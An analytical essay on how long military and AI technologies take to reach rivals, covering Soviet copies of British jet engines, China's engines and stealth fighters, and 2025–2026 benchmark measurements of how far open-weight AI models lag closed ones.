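In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy two of Rolls-Royce's best engines, the Nene and the smaller Derwent, along with the rights to manufacture them. According to the government's account in Hansard (1953), the official record of the British Parliament, Clement Attlee's Labour government classified the manufacturing rights as secret and refused to sell them. After months of hesitation and Soviet pressure, it allowed the export of 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents. According to Air & Space's *The Comet Affair*, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, warned that the Soviets might be producing copies in as little as three to five years, while Rolls-Royce was confident it would stay well ahead.

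The Soviets were quicker than Bevin feared. *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman, 2020) dates the secret decision to copy the engines to 15 February 1947, five weeks before the first of them left England. The Derwent copy first ran on 31 December that year. By October 1949 Soviet factories were producing an almost exact copy of the Nene in quantity, and squadrons were receiving the MiG-15 fighters it powered. An enlarged version had about a fifth more thrust than the original. A minister told Parliament that British experts had examined parts of MiG-15s captured in Korea and found copies of the Nene, some of them developed further (Hansard, 1951).

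British politicians argued for years about how much time the sale had saved the Soviet Union. In Hansard (1953) the Conservative minister of supply, Duncan Sandys, said it had saved two years of development work. His deputy said that Britain had led by about five years in 1946 and by three or less in 1949. Labour members replied that the Nene was obsolete and that the real secret was the "know-how", which nobody could get from an engine. Both parties had reasons to argue as they did, but the dates favour the Conservatives. The Nene first ran in October 1944, so a rival five years behind would have first run an equivalent in about October 1949, when the Soviet Union was already mass-producing one.

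The Soviet Union might have caught up fairly soon anyway. In May 1954 Soviet bombers flew over Red Square with a newer type of engine that seemed more powerful than Britain's latest, and Air & Space concludes that the Soviets had not needed foreign engines after all. That goes a little too far, since Soviet manufacturers had presumably learned a good deal from years of building Nenes.

Soviet engineers needed practice to copy the British engines. They could measure the parts, but at first they couldn't match Nimonic 80, the nickel-chromium alloy in the turbine blades. Hot metal slowly stretches under a constant load, which engineers call *creep*, and blades made of the Soviet substitute stretched much faster. Inspectors rejected more than 30 per cent of the blade castings. Each Derwent copy took 20,000 hours of labour in 1947 and still took 4,700 in March 1949. In service the engines rarely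 lasted the promised 100 hours between overhauls. But the British original was rated for only 125 hours, so a copy could fall well short of its quality and still be useful.

The Soviet Union copied a whole bomber at about the same pace. The American B-29 first flew in September 1942. In 1944 three of them made emergency landings in Siberia, and the Soviets kept them and took them apart. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, less than five years after the original and about three years after the Soviets obtained one. According to Air & Space, the engineers reproduced even the extra ashtrays that American crews had fitted. Copying such details probably saved them from having to decide, and defend, which ones mattered.

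Argentina and Egypt also had foreign engines or foreign experts, but did much worse. Britain sent Nenes and Derwents to Argentina as part of its post-war debt payments. Sirrs's *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter* describes how the German designer Kurt Tank and about 60 compatriots built a fighter there around the Nene. It flew in 1950 but never went into production because of shoddy parts, inexperienced technicians, a shortage of money and a coup. Egypt hired Ferdinand Brandner, who had developed engines for both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and about 250 German and Austrian specialists. Their engine first ran on the ground in 1963, but technical problems eventually ended the project. Egypt had experienced people but lacked the tools, materials and supporting industry that the Soviet Union had when it copied the Nene.

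### Why a modern engine is harder to copy

The gas reaching a Derwent's turbine was about 850 °C. Hotter gas gives more power from an engine of the same size, so designers have pushed the temperature up ever since. The gas in a fighter engine is now hotter than the melting point of the nickel alloys in modern blades, which is roughly 1,300 to 1,400 °C. The blades survive because cooler air from the compressor flows through narrow channels inside them and out of tiny holes, forming a film over the surface. A thin ceramic coating keeps out more of the heat. If a hole clogs or the coating flakes off, the metal underneath can fail. The gap between the blade tips and the casing also has to stay a fraction of a millimetre wide as everything heats up and expands, because a wider gap wastes gas and a narrower one lets the blades scrape.

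Making the blade is as difficult as designing it. Metal normally solidifies as many small crystals, and blades tend to crack along the boundaries between them. Since the 1980s manufacturers have avoided this by casting each blade as a single crystal. According to the blogger Aakash's *Why Jet Engines Aren’t “Made In China”* (2026), the furnace makes the metal solidify in one direction, and a narrow spiral in the mould, known as the pigtail, lets only one crystal through to form the blade. Dozens of conditions have to stay within tight limits, and a trace of dissolved gas can ruin the casting. Established manufacturers get usable blades from only 50 to 70 per cent of their castings, which is no better than Soviet factories managed with a far simpler part in the 1940s. Aakash expects a newcomer's success rate to stay in the low tens of per cent for years.

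Suppose an engine needs 60 such blades. A manufacturer that succeeds 60 per cent of the time has to cast 100, while a newcomer that succeeds 15 per cent of the time has to cast 400 and work out why 340 of them failed. According to Aakash, neither the alloys nor the science of single crystals is much of a secret. But the established companies have knowledge, much of it tacit, of which trace elements prevent which faults and what to adjust when the yield drops.

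Some faults appear only after long use, so learning takes a long time even for a company with plenty of money. The Soviet acceptance test for the Derwent copy lasted 100 hours, or just over four days of continuous running. A 4,000-hour test takes five and a half months. If a fault appears only near the end of a test and engineers need ten successive attempts to fix it, testing takes six weeks with the shorter test and more than four and a half years with the longer one. Engineers can save time by running an engine under harsher conditions than it will meet in service, but they have to know which failure they are trying to provoke. A company with decades of failure records has a better idea of that.

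Rare faults are harder still to rule out. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology*, Gilli and Gilli remark that a 0.1 per cent probability of failure is unacceptable in a fighter with a single engine. If that means one failure in 1,000 flights, it would take about 3,000 flights without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that an engine does better. An engine that failed at that rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even a perfect record over 2,000 flights would leave real doubt, and any significant change to the engine would partly restart the count.

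### China's engines

In 1975 China, unlike the Soviets in 1946, bought the rights to produce a British engine, the Rolls-Royce Spey. It expected to be in production within a decade, but Aakash dates large-scale production of the Chinese version, the WS-9, to 2013. Technical difficulty may not explain the whole delay, because it is unclear how hard China pushed the project in those years. Still, the licence evidently didn't give Chinese factories everything they needed to make the engine.

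Work on the WS-10, China's first successful modern domestic fighter engine, is usually dated to the late 1980s. China kept buying Russian AL-31 engines while it worked on the WS-10's problems, and its J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight in 2011 on imported engines. *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026) reports that a J-20 with Chinese engines made its public debut in 2021, more than thirty years after work on the WS-10 began. The WS-10 now also powers the single-engine J-10C, so the air force must trust it a good deal. The navy is also replacing its Russian engines. *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (Lenta.ru, 2026) reports that the J-15T carrier fighter now has Chinese ones.

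The WS-15, the more ambitious engine, is meant to let the J-20 cruise faster than sound without the afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. Aakash dates the start of the programme to the 1990s and production to 2023. Its American counterpart, the F119 in the F-22 fighter, went into production 22 years earlier, in 2001. The lag may be even longer, because in December 2024 the Pentagon still said that J-20 upgrades "may include" the WS-15, according to Janes.

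The most recent evidence is from 4 December 2026, when upgraded J-20As rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show. The commentator Zhang Xuefeng, quoted in *飞行员：歼-20A坐进去就不想下来 涡扇-15强劲推力揭秘* (2026), says that the J-20A has the WS-15. But Newdick (2026), in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, identifies the engines on the two aircraft seen so far as WS-10s from their nozzles. This is better evidence than Zhang's general statement about the type because it is based on photographs of particular aircraft. Newdick suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that the air force may find the latest WS-10 powerful enough.

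China has largely caught up on thrust. Newdick gives reported figures of 32,000 to 35,000 pounds for the best versions of the WS-10 and at least 36,000 for prototypes of the WS-15, while the F119 produces about 35,000. The remaining gap is in durability. Steve Russell, head of advanced projects at the American manufacturer GE Aerospace, said in September 2025 that Chinese engines need an overhaul after hundreds of hours and American ones after thousands. GE was seeking government support for its next engine, so Russell had reason to say both that America was ahead and that China was gaining, and FlightGlobal reports no data behind his figures. But the Pentagon's December 2025 report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, is broadly consistent with his account. It expects gradual progress as China works through technological barriers that delayed earlier projects.

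An air force can keep flying aircraft with short-lived engines, but doing so is expensive. A fighter that flies 200 hours a year needs an overhaul every two years if its engines last 400 hours, and every twenty years if they last 4,000. The air force with the worse engines therefore needs ten times as many overhauls, and more spare engines to use during them, which China may be willing to pay for.

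### Which part of the lag grew

The later Soviet record suggests that differences between the engines explain the contrast between China and the Soviet Union at least as much as differences between the countries do, although China was poorer in some respects and had less experience of building engines. Aakash puts the Soviet and then Russian engine industry consistently about a decade behind the West, although the same industry was mass-producing the Nene less than three years after the first British engines arrived. The table applies the simple lag model to the two cases.

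| Part of the lag | Soviet copies of British engines | China's modern fighter engines |
|---|---|---|
| Start delay | Negative: the Soviet Union was already building jet engines | Negative for the WS-15, which China began before the F119 entered production |
| Learning time | Months to measure the parts and find a substitute alloy | Decades, with much of the learning done in production |
| Building time | Short, in existing engine factories | Long, because the alloys, furnaces and inspection equipment need their own specialised suppliers |
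| Working-up time | Nine months from the Derwent copy's first run to its acceptance test | More than three years since the WS-15's first reported flight in a J-20, with its service status still unclear |

The learning and working-up times grew most. Learning and building also stopped happening at the same time, because a factory's staff have to cast blades for years before they know how to do it well, so the two times largely add together.

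Whether the drawings were kept secret made little difference in either period. The Soviet Union copied the Nene even though Britain withheld the manufacturing rights. China took nearly forty years to get the Spey into large-scale production, even though Britain had sold it the rights.

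## Systems integration: the slow spread of stealth aircraft

The theory behind American stealth aircraft was Soviet and publicly available. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, explained in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962) how to calculate the way radio waves scatter from metal objects with sharp edges. The Soviet air force neither classified nor used his work. The US Air Force translated the book in 1971 and approved the translation for unlimited public release, so anyone, including Soviet engineers, could order a copy from an American government office.

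China's engine makers lacked manufacturing skill. Building a stealth aircraft requires that skill and also *systems integration*, the ability to make many advanced parts work together without interfering with one another. For example, the shape that hides an aircraft from radar tends to make it unstable in flight.

### What the theory supplied

A radar sends out radio waves and listens for the echo. Engineers express the strength of the echo as a *radar cross-section*, the area of an idealised reflector that would return the same signal. The echo arises because the incoming wave drives electric currents in the aircraft's skin, and those currents send out waves of their own. The usual way of calculating them, called physical optics, treated each lit patch of skin as part of an endless flat sheet and assumed no current at all on the shadowed side. It gave poor answers near edges, where the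 real current is different. Ufimtsev therefore wrote the current as

*j* = *j*₀ + *j*₁,

where *j*₀ is the current from physical optics and *j*₁ is the extra current near an edge or bend. He had no general formula for *j*₁. He found the echo it produces indirectly, by treating each edge as if it belonged to an infinite wedge, a problem that mathematicians had already solved. The echo of the whole object is then the sum of the echoes from its surfaces and its edges, with corrections for waves that run from one edge to another.

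On many objects, the edges add only a little to the radar echo. But tilting flat panels so that their reflections miss the radar removes most of the echo from the surfaces, and the edges then produce much of what remains. The foreword to Ufimtsev's book mentions that edge currents sometimes contribute most of the scattered field, and that some of the results would interest radar engineers.

Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secretive design unit, the Skunk Works, recalled that his radar specialist Denys Overholser found the method in Ufimtsev's book. Rich called it "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology" (quoted by the National Security Archive). Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, thinks it mattered most at Northrop, Lockheed's competitor. Neither company could apply it directly, because the book deals with strips, disks, cylinders and cones.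 Engineers had to model an aircraft as a collection of simple shapes and run long computer calculations. Both companies had built libraries of programs for this, and Northrop had employed a group of radar physicists since the early 1960s.

In its secret assessment *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction Applicable to a Future Stealth* (1984), the CIA judged from Soviet publications that Soviet engineers understood the theory as well as the Americans did. They also kept track of American practice. Stepanov's *Antiradar Camouflage*, a Soviet book, covered the US Air Force's range for measuring radar echoes. Yet the CIA felt certain that the Soviet Union had run no stealth programme in the 1970s. It expected Soviet factories to coat existing aircraft with radar-absorbing materials, cutting their frontal radar cross-section by a factor of ten.

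The American goal was to reduce an aircraft's radar cross-section by a factor of 10,000. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the cross-section. If a radar can detect an ordinary aircraft at 300 kilometres, reducing the cross-section by a factor of ten shortens that distance to about 170 kilometres, and reducing it by a factor of 10,000 shortens it to 30.

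The Soviet Union also presumably had less reason to develop stealth aircraft, since it had made the air defences that American planners badly needed to get through. Those defences had shot down large numbers of American-made aircraft over Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

### What secrecy protected

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the Air Force began the stealth programme in 1974 at the lowest level of classification. In 1976 the Pentagon moved it to the highest. Lockheed's prototype, Have Blue, first flew on 1 December 1977 (Ponder, *December 1st is an historic day for “stealth” fighters*). The Air Force ordered a full-sized aircraft about a year later. The result, the F-117, first flew in June 1981 and became operational in 1983.

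In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States had stealth technology. It was an election year, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* quotes the Republican senator John Tower calling the disclosure "reckless grandstanding". But even Britain, the closest American ally, did not learn of the F-117 until late 1985. The Pentagon did not admit that the aircraft existed until November 1988, when it released a single photograph taken from an angle that hid much of the shape. Aviation Week obtained a better picture five months later, according to its *From The Archives*.

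The idea had been public since 1962, and the programme was never very well hidden. Westwick finds that the Soviets knew of the programme by 1975, within a year of the first studies, because they read the American trade press. Soviet military publications often cited one journalist, Bill Sweetman, according to a CIA memo described in The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*.

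Secrecy was better at protecting numbers. Published estimates of the radar cross-section of the B-2, Northrop's stealth bomber, ran from five square metres down to a millionth of a square metre. Because detection distance varies with the fourth root of cross-section, the corresponding distances differ by a factor of almost fifty, so the estimates were of very little use to a Soviet air-defence planner. American analysts had hardly better information. According to the National Security Archive, a top-secret 1985 estimate of how the Soviets might react to stealth used a drawing of a stealth aircraft from Aviation Week, and the drawing was badly wrong.

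Security added perhaps 15 per cent to the price of the B-2. It also put a barrier between the design offices and the factory floor, even though the programme's success, Westwick argues, depended on designers and machinists talking to each other. But secrecy also kept auditors and congressional committees away, and Lockheed flew Have Blue 20 months after signing the contract.

Hiding how seriously the United States took stealth may have delayed Soviet work by a few years. The CIA guessed that an intensive Soviet effort began in the early 1980s in response to the obvious American interest. Those years are a small part of the eventual lag, since Russia's first stealth fighter, the Su-57, did not fly until January 2010. The collapse of the Soviet Union surely delayed the programme far more than American classification did.

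### What China obtained

China had much more to work with than a book. In March 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117, and Chinese specialists examined the wreck. According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese hackers broke into American defence networks in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. Chinese hackers also targeted the companies building the F-35, the newest American stealth fighter. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal data from American defence contractors.

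China also bought expertise. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2's propulsion at Northrop, helped it design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect. An American court sentenced him to 32 years in prison in 2011. His help was valuable but limited to one component. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so even a very senior defector can bring only a small part of what such a team knows.

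A wreck has similar limits, because it provides samples of the coating but doesn't show how the coating was made. The radar-absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity, and a Lockheed manager said they seemed to have a metabolism. Three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch could spoil the aircraft's stealth. Iran recovered an American stealth drone that had crashed there and later displayed what it called a copy. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) points out that the model on display lacked even landing gear.

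The amount of data the hackers took is a poor guide to what they gained. In Gady's interview with both brothers for The Diplomat, Mauro Gilli said that stolen designs may be out of date, may leave out production methods, and may contain instructions that make no sense to outsiders. The J-20 also first flew in January 2011, so its designers must have settled its basic shape before some of the known thefts. That makes its first flight a weaker test of what espionage can do than the fifty terabytes suggest, though the stolen files could still have helped with sensors, software and later aircraft.

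### Thirty-four years or twelve

China's air force began using the J-20 in autumn 2017. The length of China's lag behind the United States depends on which American aircraft the J-20 is compared with.

| What is compared | United States | China | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of any stealth aircraft (Have Blue, J-20) | December 1977 | January 2011 | 33 years |
| First stealth combat aircraft in service (F-117, J-20) | 1983 | 2017 | 34 years |
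| First stealth air-superiority fighter in service (F-22, J-20) | 2005 | 2017 | 12 years |
| Start of that fighter's programme (F-22, J-20) | about 1985 | late 1990s | about 13 years |
| Performance equal to the F-22's | 2005 | Not reached by early 2019, according to Gilli and Gilli | At least 13 years |

The United States had stealth aircraft in service for 34 years before China did. That gap is a bad measure of how hard stealth was to copy, because China was not trying for most of that time. Comparing the J-20 with the F-22 gives a better measure, since both are fast, agile fighters with advanced sensors.

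The last three rows show that the F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years from the start of the programme to service. China started later but moved at about the American pace, so nearly all of the twelve-year lag was start delay in the terms of the simple lag model.

Gilli and Gilli take this as evidence that imitation no longer saves time. They may be right, but China began with factories that had built only Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. Getting from there to a stealth fighter in twenty years might have been impossible without the foreign engines, the Israeli and Russian help and the stolen files. Nobody can check this, because we can't observe how China would have done without foreign technology.

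Their evidence on cost has a smaller problem. They cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against about $143 million for an F-22, and call this a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, but those figures give 16 to 30 per cent. The saving is still modest for a country that had copied so much, and the J-20 was the less capable aircraft.

### The case that complexity protects the leader

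Gilli and Gilli begin their explanation with the growing number of parts that can interfere with one another through heat, vibration, corrosion or radio noise. The number of pairs rises with the square of the number of parts. An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs, and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. In most pairs, the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

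Software makes integration harder. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million. At 5.9 defects per thousand lines, a rate the brothers mention, the F-22's programmers would have had about 10,000 defects to find and the F-35's about 33,000. The F-117 could fly only because software constantly corrected its movements, and that software rested on more than twenty years of earlier work. Kelly Johnson, the founder of the Skunk Works, had thought the aircraft would never fly because its shape was so bad aerodynamically. A rival would have struggled to reproduce the combination of parts, even though several of them were ordinary. Airman Magazine's *Airframe* lists landing gear from one existing aircraft and environmental systems from another.

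Imitators therefore need a highly specialised industry, whereas in the First World War a car maker could switch to aircraft engines and deliver a good one within a year. Imitators also need tacit knowledge, which is now spread across such large organisations that nobody can steal all of it or hire everyone who has it.

One of Gilli and Gilli's examples supports this argument but also shows its limits, because a leader's advantage in specialised machinery lasts only until someone sells the machinery to its rivals. The Walker spy ring, run by an officer in the US Navy, told the Soviet Union how the Americans made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviet Union could not use the information until a Japanese company sold it better machines, in breach of Western export controls.

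### The Dreadnought and the J-20

Gilli and Gilli compare China with Germany before the First World War to show that imitation has become harder. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed than its predecessors that it made them obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of serious experience building warships. It had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept working on old designs until late 1905, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on turbines.

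Germany still caught up within three to five years. By 1910–11 German companies were making turbines as good as British ones without foreign partners. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp protected about as well as eight inches of British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets, according to figures cited by Gilli and Gilli. China, by contrast, had spies, foreign investment and an economy that grew more than thirtyfold between 1991 and 2017, but it still produced a fighter inferior to the F-22.

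The contrast is real but smaller than they make it, because they measure the two lags from different starting points. Germany's three to five years run from the British ship to its German equivalents, while China's twenty years run from the start of its own programme. Measured as Germany's was, from the other country's aircraft to its own, China's lag was twelve years.

Weapons also took less time to develop in 1906. Britain designed and built the *Dreadnought* in about two years, and Germany took longer than that to copy it. China took about as long over the J-20 as the United States had over the F-22. Complexity has slowed development for leaders as well as followers. Gilli and Gilli define an imitator's advantage as being able to copy a weapon faster than it was invented. By that test, the J-20 does no worse than the German battleships, though it does worse on quality.

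Germany and China also started from different positions. Krupp's armour was better than Britain's because German metallurgy was already among the best in the world, whereas China's aircraft industry in the 1990s was far behind America's. The comparison therefore can't easily separate the effect of complexity from the effect of a weaker industry. Japan's experience helps separate them. Japan was rich, led the world in much of high technology and had worked with American arms makers for decades, yet its F-2 fighter of the 1990s was no better than the American F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much. Technological backwardness cannot explain this result, though Japan made only a modest number of F-2s, which raised the price of each.

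Gilli and Gilli's most striking example is the difficulty of restarting production of the F-22, even for the United States. Production ended in 2011, and six years later the Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost about $10 billion, a quarter of what it had cost to buy the original fleet. Much of that money would have gone on tools and suppliers rather than on recovering lost knowledge. Still, the United States could not simply resume production, even though it had every drawing and many of the original engineers.

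### Whether the thesis has held up

Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*, debated the thesis in the journal that had published it, and Gilli and Gilli replied to their critics. Michael Horowitz is one of the political scientists whose earlier work Gilli and Gilli had attacked. He had written that copying a particular technology is not difficult, and warned that closer links with commercial industry could let armed forces quickly reverse-engineer one another's systems. In their article, Gilli and Gilli counter that stealth and the merging of data from many sensors often have no commercial use, so a strong civilian industry doesn't prepare a country to build them.

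The objection they heard most often was that a government with enough will and money can build what it wants, as many political scientists believe. Mauro Gilli replied to Gady that China had spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade and its best ones still blew up in ground tests. His example counters the claim that money is enough, but it doesn't rule out that money and time together would be. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) was already warning that China, unlike the Soviet Union, might match American military technology.

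Their verdict on the J-20 itself rested on thin evidence. Photographs do show forward wings and a side and rear shape that make the aircraft easier to detect. But they consider sensors and software the hardest part, and there they mostly inferred that China must be struggling because it had struggled with easier things. A few months earlier, they had written that photographs reveal almost nothing about such systems.

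China has since expanded its stealth program well beyond one rushed fighter. By 2025, outside estimates put the number of J-20s at well over 200, more than the total number of F-22s the United States built. A second stealth fighter, the J-35, appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, and in September 2025 the Chinese navy announced that the J-35 had taken off by catapult from the carrier *Fujian*. Engines have remained a weakness for longer. The upgraded J-20As photographed so far still seem to use the older of China's two modern engine types.

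Production on this scale doesn't prove that the J-20 is as hard to detect as an F-22. Both countries keep the radar cross-sections secret, and the two aircraft have never fought each other. But an air force would be unlikely to order hundreds of fighters it considered badly flawed. The claim that copying the F-22 would be slow and difficult has held up well, but not the expectation that this difficulty would keep American superiority safe for a long time.

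The theory itself gives a reason to expect this. If the main obstacle is an industry's lack of experience from earlier projects, a country that has developed one stealth fighter already has much of what it needs for the next, so its second lag should be shorter than its first.

There are signs of that, though they are hard to interpret. In December 2024 people in two Chinese cities filmed new tailless combat aircraft. Removing the tail reduces radar echoes further but makes an aircraft even harder to control. The United States had not shown the public a comparable fighter, but an Air Force official had said in 2020 that the Air Force had already secretly flown a demonstrator for its next fighter.

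## How long AI techniques take to reach rivals

Historians measure lags in weapons development by comparing the dates of first flights and explosions. For AI models, researchers can use release dates and scores on standard tests, called *benchmarks*, to work out how long it took for one model to be matched by another. Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed ones in capability. There is much less evidence on how long techniques take to reach rivals, and it consists mainly of a few cases in which a company revealed that something was possible and outsiders then reproduced it.

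Nearly all of this research uses open-weight models to represent followers, but the leading closed-model companies are much closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index of model capability, behind an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model that tied for first. A company can therefore be half a year ahead of the open-weight developers without having a lead over its closest competitor.

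### How researchers measure the gap

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In October 2025 Epoch AI used it to measure how long the best open-weight models took to match each score reached by the best closed models since January 2023. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match OpenAI's GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B for a time matched the best closed model.

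Epoch AI calculated its four-month figure of May 2026 differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous, because an open model that is probably worse can still count as level. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

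The change from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because the later figure lies inside the earlier estimate's interval and the method changed between the two estimates.

Government testers use a simpler method. They find the older closed model that performs most like a new open one and compare the release dates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking skills in July 2026, using two kinds of test, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. On one that requires a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model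 almost seven months older. These results give a range of four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model independently. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months. It rates GLM-5.2's overall ability level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

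The longest estimates come from a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks. It measured the time from when a closed model first reached a given score, such as 50 per cent, to when an open model did. Doing this at intervals of about five percentage points gave around 110 gaps. The recent gaps were four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions the organisers do not publish.

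| Who measured | Date | What they measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Time to reach the same score | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 |
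| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |

Two later measurements fall in the same range. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In the newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* found the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

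### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different end points. Epoch AI ends the lag at a statistical tie, while the analysis of 17 benchmarks ends it only when the open model has reached the score. The starting date matters too. According to Mantell and Stewart, GLM-5.3 matched the top closed models of "6-7 months ago", which means March or April if counted back from October. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on GLM-5.3 in mid-August. If the newsletter's wording is exact, the lag between announcements was only four or five months, and the rest of the time passed after GLM-5.3 was announced.

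The choice of test can matter even more. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent in its developer's own tests and narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5, so by that measure there was no lag. But eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* also reports results for the harder job of turning a flaw into a working attack. On one such test, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. On another, with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

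Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark suits a particular era of models, so it is a mistake to judge every model by one fixed set. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 99.5 per cent. Nobody could infer a lag from those scores, because both models answered nearly every question correctly.

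A less innocent explanation for the gap between public and private tests is that developers can see the public questions, and some probably train their models to do well on them or fail to remove the answers from the training data. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more, and says its own figure may therefore be too low. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But when CAISI had the model rewrite programs in a different programming language, using an unpublished benchmark, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

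The private figure of eight to ten months may be too high. Private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Closed companies have also had access to some private tests that others lacked, as OpenAI did with part of one prominent set of maths problems. Six months is a reasonable single estimate of the lag in general ability in 2026. CAISI and Epoch AI, using its stricter rule, both arrive at that figure, and it lies between the public and private estimates.

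### Turning points into months

Epoch AI also reports the gap as a difference in scores, which averaged 8 points in early 2026. How many months that represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving:

lag in months = gap in points ÷ points gained per month.

If the best closed models gain 2 points a month, a follower that is 8 points behind them lags by four months. If they gain 1.25 points a month, the same gap is a lag of 6.4 months. A follower that stays exactly four months behind is 8 points short when they gain 2 points a month and 5 points short when they gain 1.25.

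The actual rate was lower than either of these. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, a gain of about one point a month. At that rate, an 8-point gap would mean a lag of eight months, twice the published figure. The generous rule for ties explains some of the difference.

Most of the rest arises because the frontier moves in jumps. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so on the stricter rule Kimi was five months behind at release. But the lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5, which was slightly weaker than Kimi and came out in August 2025. Both figures are defensible, since the first is the time since the frontier passed Kimi's level and the second is the time since it reached that level.

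The size of a point also changes, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score as results come in. In October 2025 it described a gap of 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its May 2026 scores, those two models were less than 3 points apart. Comparing the 7-point gap from 2025 with the 8-point gap from 2026 is therefore not very useful.

### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of a technique lag is the *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained one by reinforcement learning, letting it attempt problems many times and rewarding the attempts that succeeded, and released a preview of it, o1, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. By then R1 had reached several of the benchmark scores that had set o1 apart, so the lag from disclosure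 was 4.3 months.

OpenAI knew about the technique long before releasing o1. Buck's post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, *How useful is the information you get*, traces o1 back to a project called Q*, which existed by November 2023 at the latest. OpenAI therefore discovered the technique at least ten months before it released o1 and at least about fourteen months before R1 came out.

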